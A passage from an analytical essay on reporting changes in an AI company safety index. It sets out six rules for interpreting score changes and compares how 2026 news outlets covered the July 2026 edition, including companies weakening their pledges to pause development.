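Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who have significant concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral's objection that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. Either could make scores too low. But a constant bias affects both editions, so it can't explain a change between them unless the company changes something the bias depends on, such as whether it releases its weights.

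### Rules for reporting a change

Six rules follow for publishers and for anyone who writes about their indices:

1. **Print the number next to the letter.** "OpenAI slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the C+ boundary of 2.3" tells readers that almost nothing happened. "OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C" doesn't.
2. **Give a range.** Under the assumptions of independent errors and a spread of 0.6, OpenAI's score is 2.28 plus or minus 0.21. The institute could calculate a better range from the reviewers' actual grades.
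3. **Compare the same companies.** The average fell by 0.28 points between the last two editions if Mistral counts, but by 0.16 for the eight companies in both.
4. **Compare the same indicators.** The institute doesn't publish grades for single indicators, but readers can set aside Current Harms, the only domain that gained any in July 2026.
5. **Give ranks only where the differences are clear.** Otherwise, put companies in groups.
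6. **Separate changes in method from changes in conduct.** One sentence is usually enough.

Letter grades alone are enough to apply the fourth rule roughly. xAI got an F in Current Harms both times, so that domain can account for less than 0.12 of its 0.52-point fall. At least 0.4 points of the fall came from domains whose indicators stayed the same. Meta dropped from a D+ to a D- in Current Harms, which lowered its overall score by between 0.05 and 0.17 points. Its other five domains must have added between 0.27 and 0.39 points, so its improvement looks more convincing than it does from the total alone.

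The 0.30 threshold also applies when ranking two companies in the same edition. In July 2026, Anthropic was clearly first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too close to separate, and Meta was clearly fourth. None of the remaining five was clearly ahead of the next.

The sixth rule requires the most care, because a change in evidence can look like a change in conduct. Five companies answered the institute's survey in each of the last two editions, but Meta replaced xAI in the latest one. Answering can raise a company's score because it gives reviewers more evidence and is itself an indicator. Meta's rise and xAI's fall therefore partly reflect disclosure. DeepSeek didn't answer either time, so a change in survey participation can't explain its fall.

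The survey also changed in 2026, when the institute first asked companies to describe their financial and other ties to outside evaluators. In that edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment, and reviewers criticised the lack of independent review. The reviewers may have marked down existing arrangements because they now knew more about them.

A company's conduct can also worsen without lowering its grade. According to the panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Yet Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta's from a D+ to a C-, presumably because their frameworks had improved in other ways. The publisher should report such changes separately from the grade.

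A short report on the July 2026 edition could read:

The average score of the eight companies graded in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39 out of 4.3, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek scored lower. The panel lost two members and gained one, the institute added two indicators, and xAI stopped answering the survey, so part of the fall may come from the method. Separately, reviewers found that four companies had weakened pledges to pause development.

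### How the 2026 coverage compares

Axios was right to lead with the weakened pledges, because readers can check them against the companies' own documents without relying on any grade. It also listed the companies that hadn't answered the survey and described the panel's leanings. But it gave letter grades without scores, and it reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In December 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and xAI was 0.07 ahead of Meta. The old ranks therefore meant very little, and xAI's 0.52-point fall would have been better evidence of a change than its loss of three places.

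Axios also reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, was pleased that more than half of the companies had answered the survey, since there had been little interest at first. Participation had grown since the early editions, but the share of companies answering had fallen since the previous one, from five of eight to five of nine.

Here & Now's short item, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), also led with the companies' conduct. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with Anthropic's first place, which is a sound claim because Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI. Of the headlines listed on the Future of Life Institute's website, "Nobody Gets an A" is accurate however the scores are rounded, but one that gives C+ as the top grade is accurate only if the top score is rounded down.

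Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. This overstates the result, since the index covered only nine companies, chosen mainly because they build some of the most capable models. Anthropic came first among them with a C+. A company that builds less capable models might pose far less danger without appearing in the index.

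Publishers can misread their own scores too. In a press release for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest, but the overall scores don't support this. Among the seven companies in both 2025 editions, the gap between the top three's average score and the other four's shrank from 1.35 points to 1.25, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gap then widened to 1.49 in July 2026, an increase just large enough to distinguish from chance if the reviewers' errors are independent.
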